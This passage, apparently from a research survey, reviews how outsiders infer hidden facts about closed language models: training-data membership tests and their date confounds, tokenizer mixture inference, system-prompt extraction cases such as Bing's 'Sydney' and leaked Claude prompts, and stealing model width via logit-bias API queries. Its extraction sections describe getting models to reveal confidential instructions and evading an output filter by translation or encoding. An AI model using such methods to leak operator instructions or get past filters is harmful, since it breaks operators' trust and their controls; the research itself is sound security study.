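|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 31% | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 57% | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
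| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 78% | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |

GPT-4o could pick out human writing 78 per cent of the time even in books it should not have seen, so a high quiz score alone does not show that a book was in its training data. The evidence is that the model scored higher on earlier books. The result for paywalled text rests on 19 earlier books and only 5 later ones. An AUROC of 0.82 means that the earlier book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of an earlier and a later book.

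Rosenblat and colleagues tested this result by shuffling the "earlier" and "later" labels among the books 5,000 times. Only 1.4 per cent of the shuffles produced an AUROC as high. When they removed any one book, the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.87. GPT-4o also did at least as well when models other than Claude wrote the paraphrases, so the result does not depend on Claude's style.

Another check exposed a problem with the controls. The researchers moved the cutoff to false dates to see whether the effect would persist. False dates before the real one gave a weaker separation, as expected if GPT-4o had been trained on the earlier books, but some later dates gave a stronger one. They then found that two of the five control books had been partly available before the cutoff as early drafts on O'Reilly's platform. If GPT-4o was trained on these drafts, the reported AUROC is too low. Leaving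 out one of the two books raised the AUROC for all text, free and paywalled together, from 0.79 to 0.86.

The comparison with free text is much less convincing. A preview consists largely of chapter openings, which are written differently from the rest of a book. When the researchers compared the last free passage of each chapter with the first paywalled one, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.80 for the free passages and 0.74 for the paywalled ones. GPT-4o Mini, which showed little recognition overall, scored 0.79 on the free passages here, which suggests that the measure can fluctuate a lot with so few control books. Rosenblat and colleagues do not claim that the paywall itself explains any difference.

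As with extracted passages, the result cannot show where OpenAI got any paywalled text. All the tested books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but passages could also have come from quotations on the web or from users who pasted them into ChatGPT. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, is chief executive of the publisher, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. The study gives reasonable grounds for asking OpenAI about these books, but it used too few controls for a firm conclusion.

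### Tests that detect dates

Compared with texts suspected of being in the training data, control texts from after the training cutoff mention later events, use newer terms and may have different formatting. A test can therefore separate the two groups without detecting whether the model was trained on either.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of control texts affects the results. They tested five scoring methods on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training collection, the Pile, comes with a portion that the models were not trained on, so the controls could come from the same sources and period as the training texts. The AUROC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except program code. The researchers then replaced the Wikipedia controls with articles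 written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the ones in the training set. For the largest model, the best method's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.80, even though the model and training texts had not changed.

Maini and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested Min-K% Prob, a popular method that scores a text by its least likely tokens. Its AUROC was close to 0.7 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages divided by date, but close to 0.5, or chance, on matched Wikipedia passages.

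In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple program to tell the groups in the date-based sets apart from word counts alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, mostly by using years such as 2014 and 2023. On BookMIA, a set of passages from copyrighted books, it reached 0.94 with the help of formatting differences in words such as "didn't". An earlier study had reported an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting BookMIA texts in the training data of GPT-3, a closed model. The word counter did better without using GPT-3, so the 0.88 cannot count as evidence of what OpenAI trained on. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*.

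Testing is difficult partly because most texts leave only faint traces in a large model. Developers usually train on an enormous collection for about one pass, so few texts have much individual effect. Membership is also not clear-cut for ordinary writing, because texts outside the training set can share many phrases with texts in it. Duan and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the seven-word sequences in held-out program code also occurred in the training set.

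DE-COP is less exposed to the date problem than these methods because it compares each paragraph with paraphrases that contain the same names, dates and ideas. Rosenblat and colleagues also argue that a change in language over time should have affected GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o but scored near chance. This supports their argument but does not settle it, because a smaller model may be worse at detecting such a change, just as it may memorize less.

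### Why a test may never amount to proof

Better matching may not be enough. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot establish the false-positive rate for a closed model at all. To accuse a developer of using text *x*, one needs to know how often the test would flag *x* if the developer had trained the same model without it:

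FPR = P(test flags x | model trained without x)

Measuring this rate directly would require retraining the model, probably many times, on the same data without *x*. Outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this, so they instead measure how often the test flags other texts, and the two rates may differ.

Zhang and colleagues consider two ways around this. One is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff, so that language has had little time to change. But the developer may have collected texts from that source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the suspected texts were in the training data, or may have added newer text without announcing a new cutoff. The method also cannot be used for older works.

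Maini and colleagues proposed comparing a published text with versions that its author could have published but did not, such as unreleased drafts. In response, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because people wrote about Harry Potter online after the novels were published. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had been trained on the novels. The same objection applies to *Speak, Memory*, where models may have learned some of the correct names from writing about the books.

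They accept three kinds of evidence as sound. One is extraction of long passages word for word. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the published text that a model trained on it may pick up. The third is a canary, a random string that the publisher inserts before release. Suppose a news site hides a random nine-digit number in an article. If the model was not trained on the article, the true number is no more likely to look familiar than any of the other billion possibilities. The probability that it ranks among the *k* most familiar of *N* candidates is therefore at most

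FPR ≤ k / N

If the planted canary ranks in the top 1 per cent, researchers know without retraining the model that the false-positive rate is at most 1 per cent. However, publishers must plant canaries in advance, so the method cannot help with books already in circulation.

### Better-controlled benchmarks

Since these criticisms, researchers have tried to build fairer comparisons, but the date problem has persisted. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tested a new black-box method partly on an updated version of WikiMIA, and noted that the update probably had the same flaw as the original.

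In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a more carefully designed benchmark on OLMo 2, a model whose complete training data are public. They matched members and controls on three characteristics, searched the training data for the controls and removed any they found, and covered the later stages of training as well as the first. They also made a deliberately mismatched version so that researchers can measure how much a difference between the groups distorts a method's results.

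Such a benchmark can expose a method that only detects a text's date, but it cannot give the false-positive rate for GPT-4o or any other closed model. That rate depends on the model, its training data and the text being tested. Zhang and colleagues had already raised this objection to tests on open models.

### What a tokenizer reveals about its data

Besides using membership inference to test for particular texts, outsiders can estimate the proportions of different languages and program code in a developer's training data. They do this from the file that defines the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Some developers of closed models publish this file, and customers use it to work out in advance what a query will cost.

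Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, which for English text are single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. The published file lists the merges in order, so it records which pair was most frequent at each step. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a combination that is rare in prose but common in code.

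Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this observation into a method of measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pair "t" and "h" occurs 30 times per thousand characters of English and 10 times per thousand characters of code, while a semicolon and line break occur 0 and 25 times. Let α be the English share of the data. If the procedure merged "th" first, then

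30α + 10(1 − α) ≥ 0α + 25(1 − α)

so α is at least one third. Suppose it merged the semicolon and line break next, ahead of "i" and "n", which occur 20 times in English and 5 times in code. Then

0α + 25(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 5(1 − α)

and α is at most one half. Each further merge adds more such inequalities. Hayase and colleagues counted pairs in public samples of each language and kind of text, and had a computer find the proportions that came closest to satisfying them all.

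They first tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was around 0.015 percentage points. It rose to about 1.3 points for mixtures of different kinds of English, such as books and web pages, whose vocabulary is more alike. When they trained the tokenizers on web text but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the error for ten languages was about 1.7 points. Estimates for commercial tokenizers are probably less accurate than the best of these results, because nobody outside the companies has a sample of the actual data.

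OpenAI had said that it trained GPT-2 on English web pages, and the method estimates that 99.1 per cent of the tokenizer's training data was English. The data for the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-3.5 and reused for GPT-4 appears to have been 62.6 per cent code and only 3.2 per cent text in languages other than English. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the estimated share of other languages rises to 39 per cent, and the most common are French, Russian and Spanish, at just under 3 per cent each. Books make up an estimated 7 per cent of the data for both the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o tokenizers. The data for the tokenizer used in Anthropic's first two Claude generations seems to have been 57.5 per cent code, but Anthropic did not publish Claude 3's tokenizer.

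### The tokenizer's data and the model's data

These percentages describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which a developer may choose separately from the text used to train the model. For example, Meta reported that books made up 4.5 per cent of the training data for its first LLaMA model, but Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23.1 per cent of the tokenizer's text. They suspect that Meta favoured books for the tokenizer because books use more standard vocabulary.

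Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share one, so researchers cannot use it to find differences between their training data. Llama 3's tokenizer contains the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's and appends 27,744 more. The estimate of 62.6 per cent code is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI expected its models to handle than of how much code GPT-4 learned from.

Single tokens in a vocabulary can also be evidence of what was in the tokenizer's data, because a long phrase becomes one token only if it was very frequent there. Chinese has no spaces between words, so whole phrases can become single tokens. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Chinese speakers who read its vocabulary found that many of the longest Chinese tokens were phrases from gambling and pornography spam. OpenAI probably built the tokenizer from Chinese web pages without removing much of the spam.

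GPT-4o may not have learned from the same pages, because OpenAI could have cleaned the data before training the model. The spam phrases would then still be in the vocabulary, but the model would have had few examples to learn from. Hayase and colleagues note that such a mismatch can produce "glitch tokens", which cause a model to behave erratically. A strange response to a spam phrase may be a sign that the phrase was common in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's training data.

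## Recovering hidden instructions

Outsiders can recover training text only if the model memorized it. A system prompt is easier to recover because the operator (the company that runs the product) supplies it with every conversation. Verifying that the recovered prompt is real is harder, because language models can also make up plausible instructions for a chatbot.

### Why a system prompt can leak

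When a user sends a message, the product's software joins the system prompt (the operator's instructions), the conversation so far and the new message into one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. The model can draw on any earlier token, so it can copy the operator's instructions into its reply as well as follow them. The operator cannot withhold the instructions from the model, because the model can follow only instructions that are in its input.

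Many models use special markers to separate the operator's text from the user's, and developers train the models to give the operator's text priority. The markers only label the text, so whether a model withholds the operator's prompt depends on its training, which may fail when a request is unlike the ones it was trained to refuse.

Operators often instruct models to keep their prompts secret. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested how much this helps by giving four models known prompts and then trying to recover them. They used a separate model to score how similar each recovered prompt was in meaning to the real one, with a score near 1 indicating nearly the same meaning. Without any protection, the average score was 0.72. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it to 0.68, and a detailed description of known extraction methods lowered it to 0.59. For Claude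 Opus 4.5, the plain instruction made no useful difference.

### How to check that a prompt is genuine

Outsiders most often check a recovered prompt by repeating the request in new sessions, from other accounts and in different words, to see whether the results agree. They assume that an invented prompt would vary. The test is stricter for longer texts. If a model is improvising and gives each token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the same 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts.

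Agreement between answers is sometimes weaker evidence that they are accurate. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same request yields nearly the same answer every time, whether or not it is true. Different users can also get the same false text if the model learned it in training, for instance from another product's prompt that had leaked online.

Comparing an extracted prompt with known text gives better evidence. Some companies publish a version of the prompt, and some prompts are inside software that customers install. Zheng and colleagues extracted the instructions of an assistant within Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and compared them with text that others had obtained by taking the software apart. The wording differed, but the similarity score was 0.94, and both versions prohibited the assistant from creating, changing or deleting files.

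Outsiders can also test whether a product behaves as the text of its prompt would lead them to expect. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) tried an example from the prompt that Anthropic had published for Claude Fable 5.1. In the example, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw the copyrighted character and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison entered the parent's request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. Such an odd detail is unlikely to appear by chance, so the same test could provide evidence that a leaked, unpublished prompt is authentic.

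As with other claims about closed models, confirmation by the company is the strongest evidence.

### Extraction under controlled conditions

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often extraction works by trying to recover prompts they already knew. They tested 11 models on 853 prompts they had not used to develop the method: 500 machine-written instructions, 200 opening messages from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 153 descriptions of roles for a chatbot to play. For most models, they sent 105 requests per prompt, five written by hand and the rest paraphrases by GPT-4. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

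They counted a prompt as exactly recovered if the output contained every sentence of it word for word. A looser criterion used the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed:

share recovered = LCS(prompt, output) / number of tokens in the prompt

An attempt met this criterion if the share was at least 90 per cent. The table gives success rates for five of the models, averaged over the three groups of prompts.

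| Model | Every sentence exact (%) | At least 90 per cent of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 48.7 | 67.9 |
| Vicuna 1.3, 13 billion | 74.1 | 93.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion | 59.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 63.3 | 86.0 |

An outsider facing a real product cannot calculate either measure, so the researchers also built a program that estimates whether an output is genuine. They took 16,000 outputs from a separate set of prompts and trained a small language model to predict what share of the true prompt each one contained. The program judges an output *eᵢ* by comparing it with the other outputs obtained from the same target. Because the order in which it reads them can affect the result, it averages over different orders π:

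P(eᵢ) = average over π of f(eᵢ | π(the other outputs))

The output with the highest P becomes the final guess. Among the models with detailed reported results, guesses with P above 90 per cent were correct more than 90 per cent of the time, except for Alpaca, where 80 per cent were correct. But every target in the experiment had a prompt, so the test did not measure how often the program would accept an invented prompt from a model with no hidden instructions.

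The researchers then tried an output filter, which returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared five consecutive words with the prompt. This reduced success to zero for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when requests asked for the prompt as written. But a capable model can write the prompt in an altered form that the filter does not detect and the recipient can convert back. With such requests, the researchers recovered approximate versions of 68 to 80 per cent of the prompts from Llama 2 Chat despite the filter, but almost none from the much weaker Alpaca.

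### Longer prompts and misleading scores

The prompts in that study were short, and commercial ones have since grown. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an older extraction method on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. The method did worse at each higher level, and also when the software showed users only the final answer without the model's intermediate reasoning, as many products now do. The 2023 success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a single simple method would work today.

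Li and colleagues also show that scores based on shared words can be badly wrong. In one of their examples, the real prompt tells an assistant to open the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A false version tells it to refuse each of these tasks. The false version scores 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a version with the right content in different words scores 27. The false version would also pass the 90 per cent criterion used in 2023, because it contains 20 of the real prompt's 21 words in the right order.

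Similarity of meaning is also a flawed measure of success, as the largest recent survey shows. In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues applied an automated method to 41 models, 12 of them closed, and reported success with all 41. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts had an average similarity of at least 0.7, both within one type of request and across different types. As they acknowledge, this measures whether the attempts agree with each other, not whether they match the real prompt. By their classification, only one model, xAI's Grok, returned the actual wording of a prompt. Another 29 per cent of the models returned detailed descriptions of specific rules, and 68 per cent returned little more than the model's supposed identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

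Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of these never named the right one in further attempts. A company is unlikely to write a prompt that credits its model to a competitor, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models learned the false identities from training text produced by other companies' models. All 11 still passed the consistency test, so a model can give a stable account of its instructions that comes from its training rather than from a prompt.

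Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt to find. The researchers used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' APIs, and a chat product's system prompt does not necessarily apply to API requests. Anthropic's *System prompts* states, for example, that updates to the prompts in Claude's apps do not affect the API. Over half of the 41 models also had public weights, so any company can run them without hidden instructions.

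The method did better where the researchers could check it. In experiments with known prompts, the consistency score correlated closely with similarity to the real text (r = 0.94). xAI has published Grok's system prompt on GitHub, and the extracted version scored 0.89 against it. The scores were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming tools whose prompts are in their public source code. This is fairly good evidence that the method can recover the gist of a prompt when one exists, but the claim of success with all 41 models is much too strong.

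### Bing Chat and "Sydney"

In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft introduced a chatbot for its Bing search engine, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to output its confidential instructions. The instructions covered how the chatbot should introduce itself, which languages it supported and how it should behave. They also included its internal name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. The OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023) lists the episode among AI incidents.

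Two pieces of evidence supported the text before Microsoft commented on it. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained matching instructions by a different route, according to MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack*. Ordinary users also reported that the chatbot called itself Sydney when they asked about its origins. This evidence made it unlikely that the chatbot had made up the text, but could not show that Microsoft had written each rule.

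Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the prompt Liu had first obtained was genuine, according to an update to Ars Technica's report, as reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, told The Verge that Sydney was an internal code name for an earlier chat experience and that the company was phasing it out (*These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*).

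Microsoft had used the name Sydney before it launched Bing Chat. Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum in which a user in India complained of hostile replies from a chatbot called Sydney, although the magazine could not verify those replies. Roulston explained that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature under that name in India in late 2020, using earlier models. The prompt had therefore revealed part of the product's history, but the name could not identify the model behind Bing Chat because Microsoft had already used it with other models.

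The leaks continued after this episode. When Zhang and colleagues later tested Bing Chat, it had instructions to refuse to discuss its rules, and an English request for the prompt failed. They suspected that a filter was blocking the exact text. They obtained the prompt in Japanese and translated it back, so they recovered its content but not its exact English wording.

### Claude's published and extracted prompts

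Researchers can make a fuller comparison with Anthropic's prompts, because the company has published many of them. Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its technical staff, published a version of Claude 3's prompt in March 2024. That August, Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its consumer chat products and promised to update them, as Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes*. Readers can now compare successive versions in the company's archive.

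Zhang and colleagues compared Askell's text, dated 4 March, with what they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet about nine days later. The two were very similar, but the extracted version lacked three sentences, which dealt with stereotyping, controversial topics, and helping people express views that Claude disagreed with. It also had an extra sentence saying that Claude could not open links or videos. Attempts in several languages produced the same differences, so the researchers thought that Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime. This is plausible, but a model could also omit the same sentences every time, so the consistent results do not prove that the prompt changed.

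Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, made a larger comparison using public collections of leaked prompts. They matched five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked prompts for the same models and counted how many of the five-word sequences in each published prompt also appeared in its leaked counterpart.

| Claude model | Published prompt (words) | Leaked prompt (words) | Published sequences found in the leak (%) |
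|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38 |

For four of the models, the leaks contained most of the published text, which is good evidence that the leaks came from real prompts. The match for Sonnet 4.6 is too weak to show this, and Patsakis and colleagues treat it as an outlier. The leaks also contained, on average, about 17,000 words that Anthropic had not published. The match with the published text makes these words more credible but cannot confirm them, since a leak could mix text from the real prompt with invented or outdated material.

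Most of the additional text describes tools, such as web search and file creation, and how the model should use them. Patsakis and colleagues classified about 57 per cent of the words in the five leaked prompts as instructions for tools and procedures, compared with 17 per cent in the published ones. Safety took up a smaller share of the leaked prompts, 8.9 per cent compared with 34.5 per cent, but they still contain more text about it because they are longer. Multiplying these shares by the average lengths gives roughly 1,800 words on safety in a leaked prompt and 1,100 in a published one.

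Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that, for current models, it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The omissions can affect how outsiders interpret a change. The prompt for Fable 5 said when Claude could end a conversation with an abusive user, but Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentioned this, so it looked as if Anthropic had removed the feature. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it and got a detailed description of the rules, which the model attributed to an unpublished block of instructions. The model's explanation is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Anthropic's documentation.

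These additional blocks also make it risky to treat a series of leaks as a record of how the product changed. Two people who extract a prompt on the same day may get different text because they have different features switched on. An average of 1,319 words changed between releases in Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models, compared with 15,049 in one collector's series of leaked Claude prompts. Patsakis and colleagues attribute this gap to the instability of the leaks, not to changes in the product.

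### The document behind Claude Opus 4.5's character

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss recovered a hidden document of about 11,000 words from Claude Opus 4.5. It described Anthropic's mission and the values and conduct the company wanted from Claude. Weiss had asked the model for its system prompt on the day of its release. Recent Claude models often invented sections at the start of their prompts, so he was wary of the results. But several outputs mentioned a section called "soul_overview", which seemed unusually specific. When he asked for that section, the model produced the document.

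Weiss regenerated the response ten times. Willison (2025) quotes him in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* as saying that the only difference was one missing parenthesis. Gizmodo reported in *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* that other users obtained passages with identical wording. Weiss concluded that Anthropic had used the document to train the model rather than putting it in the system prompt.

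A system prompt is part of the input, so the model can copy it token by token, and an operator can change it for the next conversation. Text learned in training is not in the input, so the model has to reconstruct it from the weights, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with *1984*, and may leave out or alter phrases. It also stays with the model wherever customers use it, even without a system prompt, until the developer changes the weights.

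Ten nearly identical responses were therefore strong evidence that the model had memorized the text, provided that the software chose its tokens with some randomness. They did not show who had written it or why it was in the training data. Askell confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on that document, including in supervised learning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate example texts. She added that extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Her statement therefore confirms the origin and general content of Weiss's text, but not every sentence.

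Anthropic published a finished version, which it calls Claude's constitution, on 21 January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). Two employees who shared the announcement on a discussion forum wrote that the constitution included almost everything in the earlier document and was more than twice as long. Weiss's text had about 14,000 tokens, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the constitution at over 35,000, more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

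The constitution cannot show exactly how accurate Weiss's text was. Askell had said that Anthropic was still revising the document, so a sentence that appears in only one of the two versions could be an error by the model or a later edit. Outsiders could tell which only if they had the draft that Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's description of how it uses the constitution may help to explain why Opus 4.5 knew the earlier version so well. The company uses the text at several stages of training and has Claude write further training material from it, including sample conversations, model answers and rankings of possible responses. If Anthropic used the earlier version in a similar way, Opus 4.5 would have learned from the same ideas and phrases many times.

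### What hidden instructions reveal

An ordinary system prompt reveals more about how a product works than about its company's values. Patsakis and colleagues analysed 407 prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 companies, and classified 58 per cent of the words as instructions for tools and procedures and about 5 per cent as safety policy. Emphatic rules, marked by words such as "never" or "critical", concerned the use of tools 639 times and harmful content 56 times. These proportions are approximate, because the classifier was right for only 35 of 48 passages in a small check, but such errors could not easily explain so wide a gap.

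Recovered prompts can also show connections between products. The prompt for Tencent's programming assistant CodeBuddy introduces the assistant with the same sentence as the prompt for an older tool, Cline, except for the name. Half of its five-word sequences also appear in Cline's prompt. These matches are good evidence that the two prompts share source text. The prompts for Anthropic's and Perplexity's browser assistants overlap by 40 per cent, but Patsakis and colleagues point out that the text alone does not show who influenced whom.

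Other rules may reflect a company's past problems. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compares them to warning signs, which often exist because somebody once did the thing they forbid. Fable 5.1's prompt gained rules against reproducing song lyrics within days of reports that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. The timing makes a connection plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed one.

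A recovered prompt can help identify the model behind another company's product. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 test services, each running on one of six known models, then extracted each service's prompt and gave it to all six models. They picked the model whose answers were most like the service's. They were right 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing. The method works only if the true model is among the candidates, and it doesn't reveal how the model was made.

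A company ordinarily has no reason to include parameter counts, training compute or sources of training data in a system prompt, because the model does not need these facts to do its job. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 so that Claude can answer questions about recent events sensibly. This date is Anthropic's own description of the model, and the company's documentation already includes it.

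Outsiders also can't tell from an instruction alone how the model would behave without it. A rule against flattery might correct a strong tendency or guard against a rare one. Outsiders could find out by running the same model through the API with and without the rule. But Patsakis and colleagues examined only the text of the prompts, and they leave open whether differences between prompts change what the products do.

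## Recovering a model's width from output probabilities

For a time, outsiders could calculate a closed model's width, or hidden dimension, from the probabilities that its API returned. Two groups of researchers published ways to do this in March 2024. OpenAI told one group that its figures were exactly right, so these widths are among the best-supported facts that outsiders have discovered about closed models.

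### The softmax bottleneck

A model's logits are the product of a fixed matrix *W* and a final vector *h* that changes with every prompt. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of *W*, which has only as many columns as *h* has entries. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) treated this limit as a weakness because it prevents a model from representing every possible pattern of next-word probabilities. Researchers can also use the limit to find the model's width. The table shows the matrix *W* and the logits for three prompts in a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two.

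| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt A, *h* = (1, 2) | Prompt B, *h* = (2, 1) | Prompt C, *h* = (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose an outsider can see the logits but not *W* or *h*. The logits for A and B are not multiples of each other, so the width is at least two. The logits for C equal twice A plus B in every row, so an outsider who knew only the first two, 4 and 5, could work out this mixture and predict the other three. The same would be true of any further prompt, so the width is exactly two.

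In general, if *Q* is a table with one column of logits per prompt and *H* is the table of the corresponding final vectors, then

Q = W H, so rank(Q) ≤ d

where *d* is the width and the rank is the number of independent columns. The two are equal if the prompts are numerous and varied enough and *W* has no redundant columns.

APIs return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant that varies by prompt. Researchers can remove this constant by subtracting each prompt's average log-probability over the whole vocabulary, which adds no new dimensions. Current designs still have this bottleneck, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) notes that vocabularies are commonly much larger than the hidden dimension.

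### Finding the width of a real model

Computers round their results, so no real set of logits is an exact mixture of earlier ones. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent patterns and gives the strength of each, called its singular value. For the toy table, the singular values are about 12.8, 2.8 and 0. Rounding would make the third value tiny instead of zero, but the sharp drop after the second would still show that the width is two.

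In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) looked for this fall by finding the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. They first tested the method on open models, including Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, the singular values showed no fall because each new prompt still added a dimension. With more prompts, the number of large singular values stopped growing and the fall appeared after the 2,047th value.

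The method gave the correct width, or missed it by one, for five of six open models, including a version of LLaMA with a width of 8,192. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a width of 768, but the method gave 757 because the model's final vectors vary in only 757 directions at its normal precision. The researchers found the other eleven directions, which were very weak, when they ran the model at higher precision. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model noticeably uses, which can be slightly fewer than it has.

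Companies often store weights in fewer bits to save memory, which adds rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues tested their method on LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight and recovered the same width each time.

### Rebuilding the logits from an API

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned a complete set of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a logit bias of between −100 and 100 to as many as 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. They noted the most likely token for a prompt, *r*, and then added a large bias *B* to four other tokens, which lifted them into the top five alongside *r*. If *y* is a log-probability that the API reports with the bias in place, the logit of token *i* relative to that of *r* is

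zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

The constant that separates log-probabilities from logits is the same for both tokens, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. In the toy model, token 3 is the most likely for prompt A. If an outsider adds 5 to the logit of token 4, the API reports about −0.20 for token 4 and −2.20 for token 3. The formula gives −0.20 + 2.20 − 5 = −3, which matches token 4's original logit of 0 minus token 3's logit of 3.

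The researchers could rebuild all the logits for a prompt by going through the vocabulary four tokens at a time, which takes 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. To find only the width, they needed logits for a number of tokens slightly larger than the width, so they could skip most of the vocabulary.

They also showed that a much more restrictive API would still leak the logits. Suppose it reports only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. A user can lower the logit of some other token *t* by 1 and see how much more likely the top token becomes. If y is the top token's log-probability before the change and y′ is its log-probability afterwards, the original probability of *t* is

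p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

Say the top token has a probability of 0.5 and *t* has 0.1. The bias divides *t*'s weight by *e*, or about 2.718, which reduces it to 0.037. The weights now add up to 0.937 instead of 1, so the top token's probability rises to 0.5 / 0.937, or 0.534. Its log-probability rises from −0.693 to −0.628. The difference y − y′ is −0.065, and the formula returns (0.937 − 1) / (0.368 − 1), which is 0.1.

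This works poorly for rare tokens. If *t* has a probability of one in a million, the top token's log-probability changes by only about 0.0000006, which rounding can easily hide.

Even if the API returns no log-probabilities, a user can measure the gap between two tokens' logits. The gap equals the bias needed to make the lower-scoring token replace the other as the model's output. The researchers measured how many queries each approach took and how many binary digits of the true logits it got right.

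| Approach | What the API returns | Queries per logit | Correct binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the top token | Five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Change in the top token | One log-probability | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Search for the bias, one token at a time | Text only | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Search for the bias, many tokens at once | Text only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

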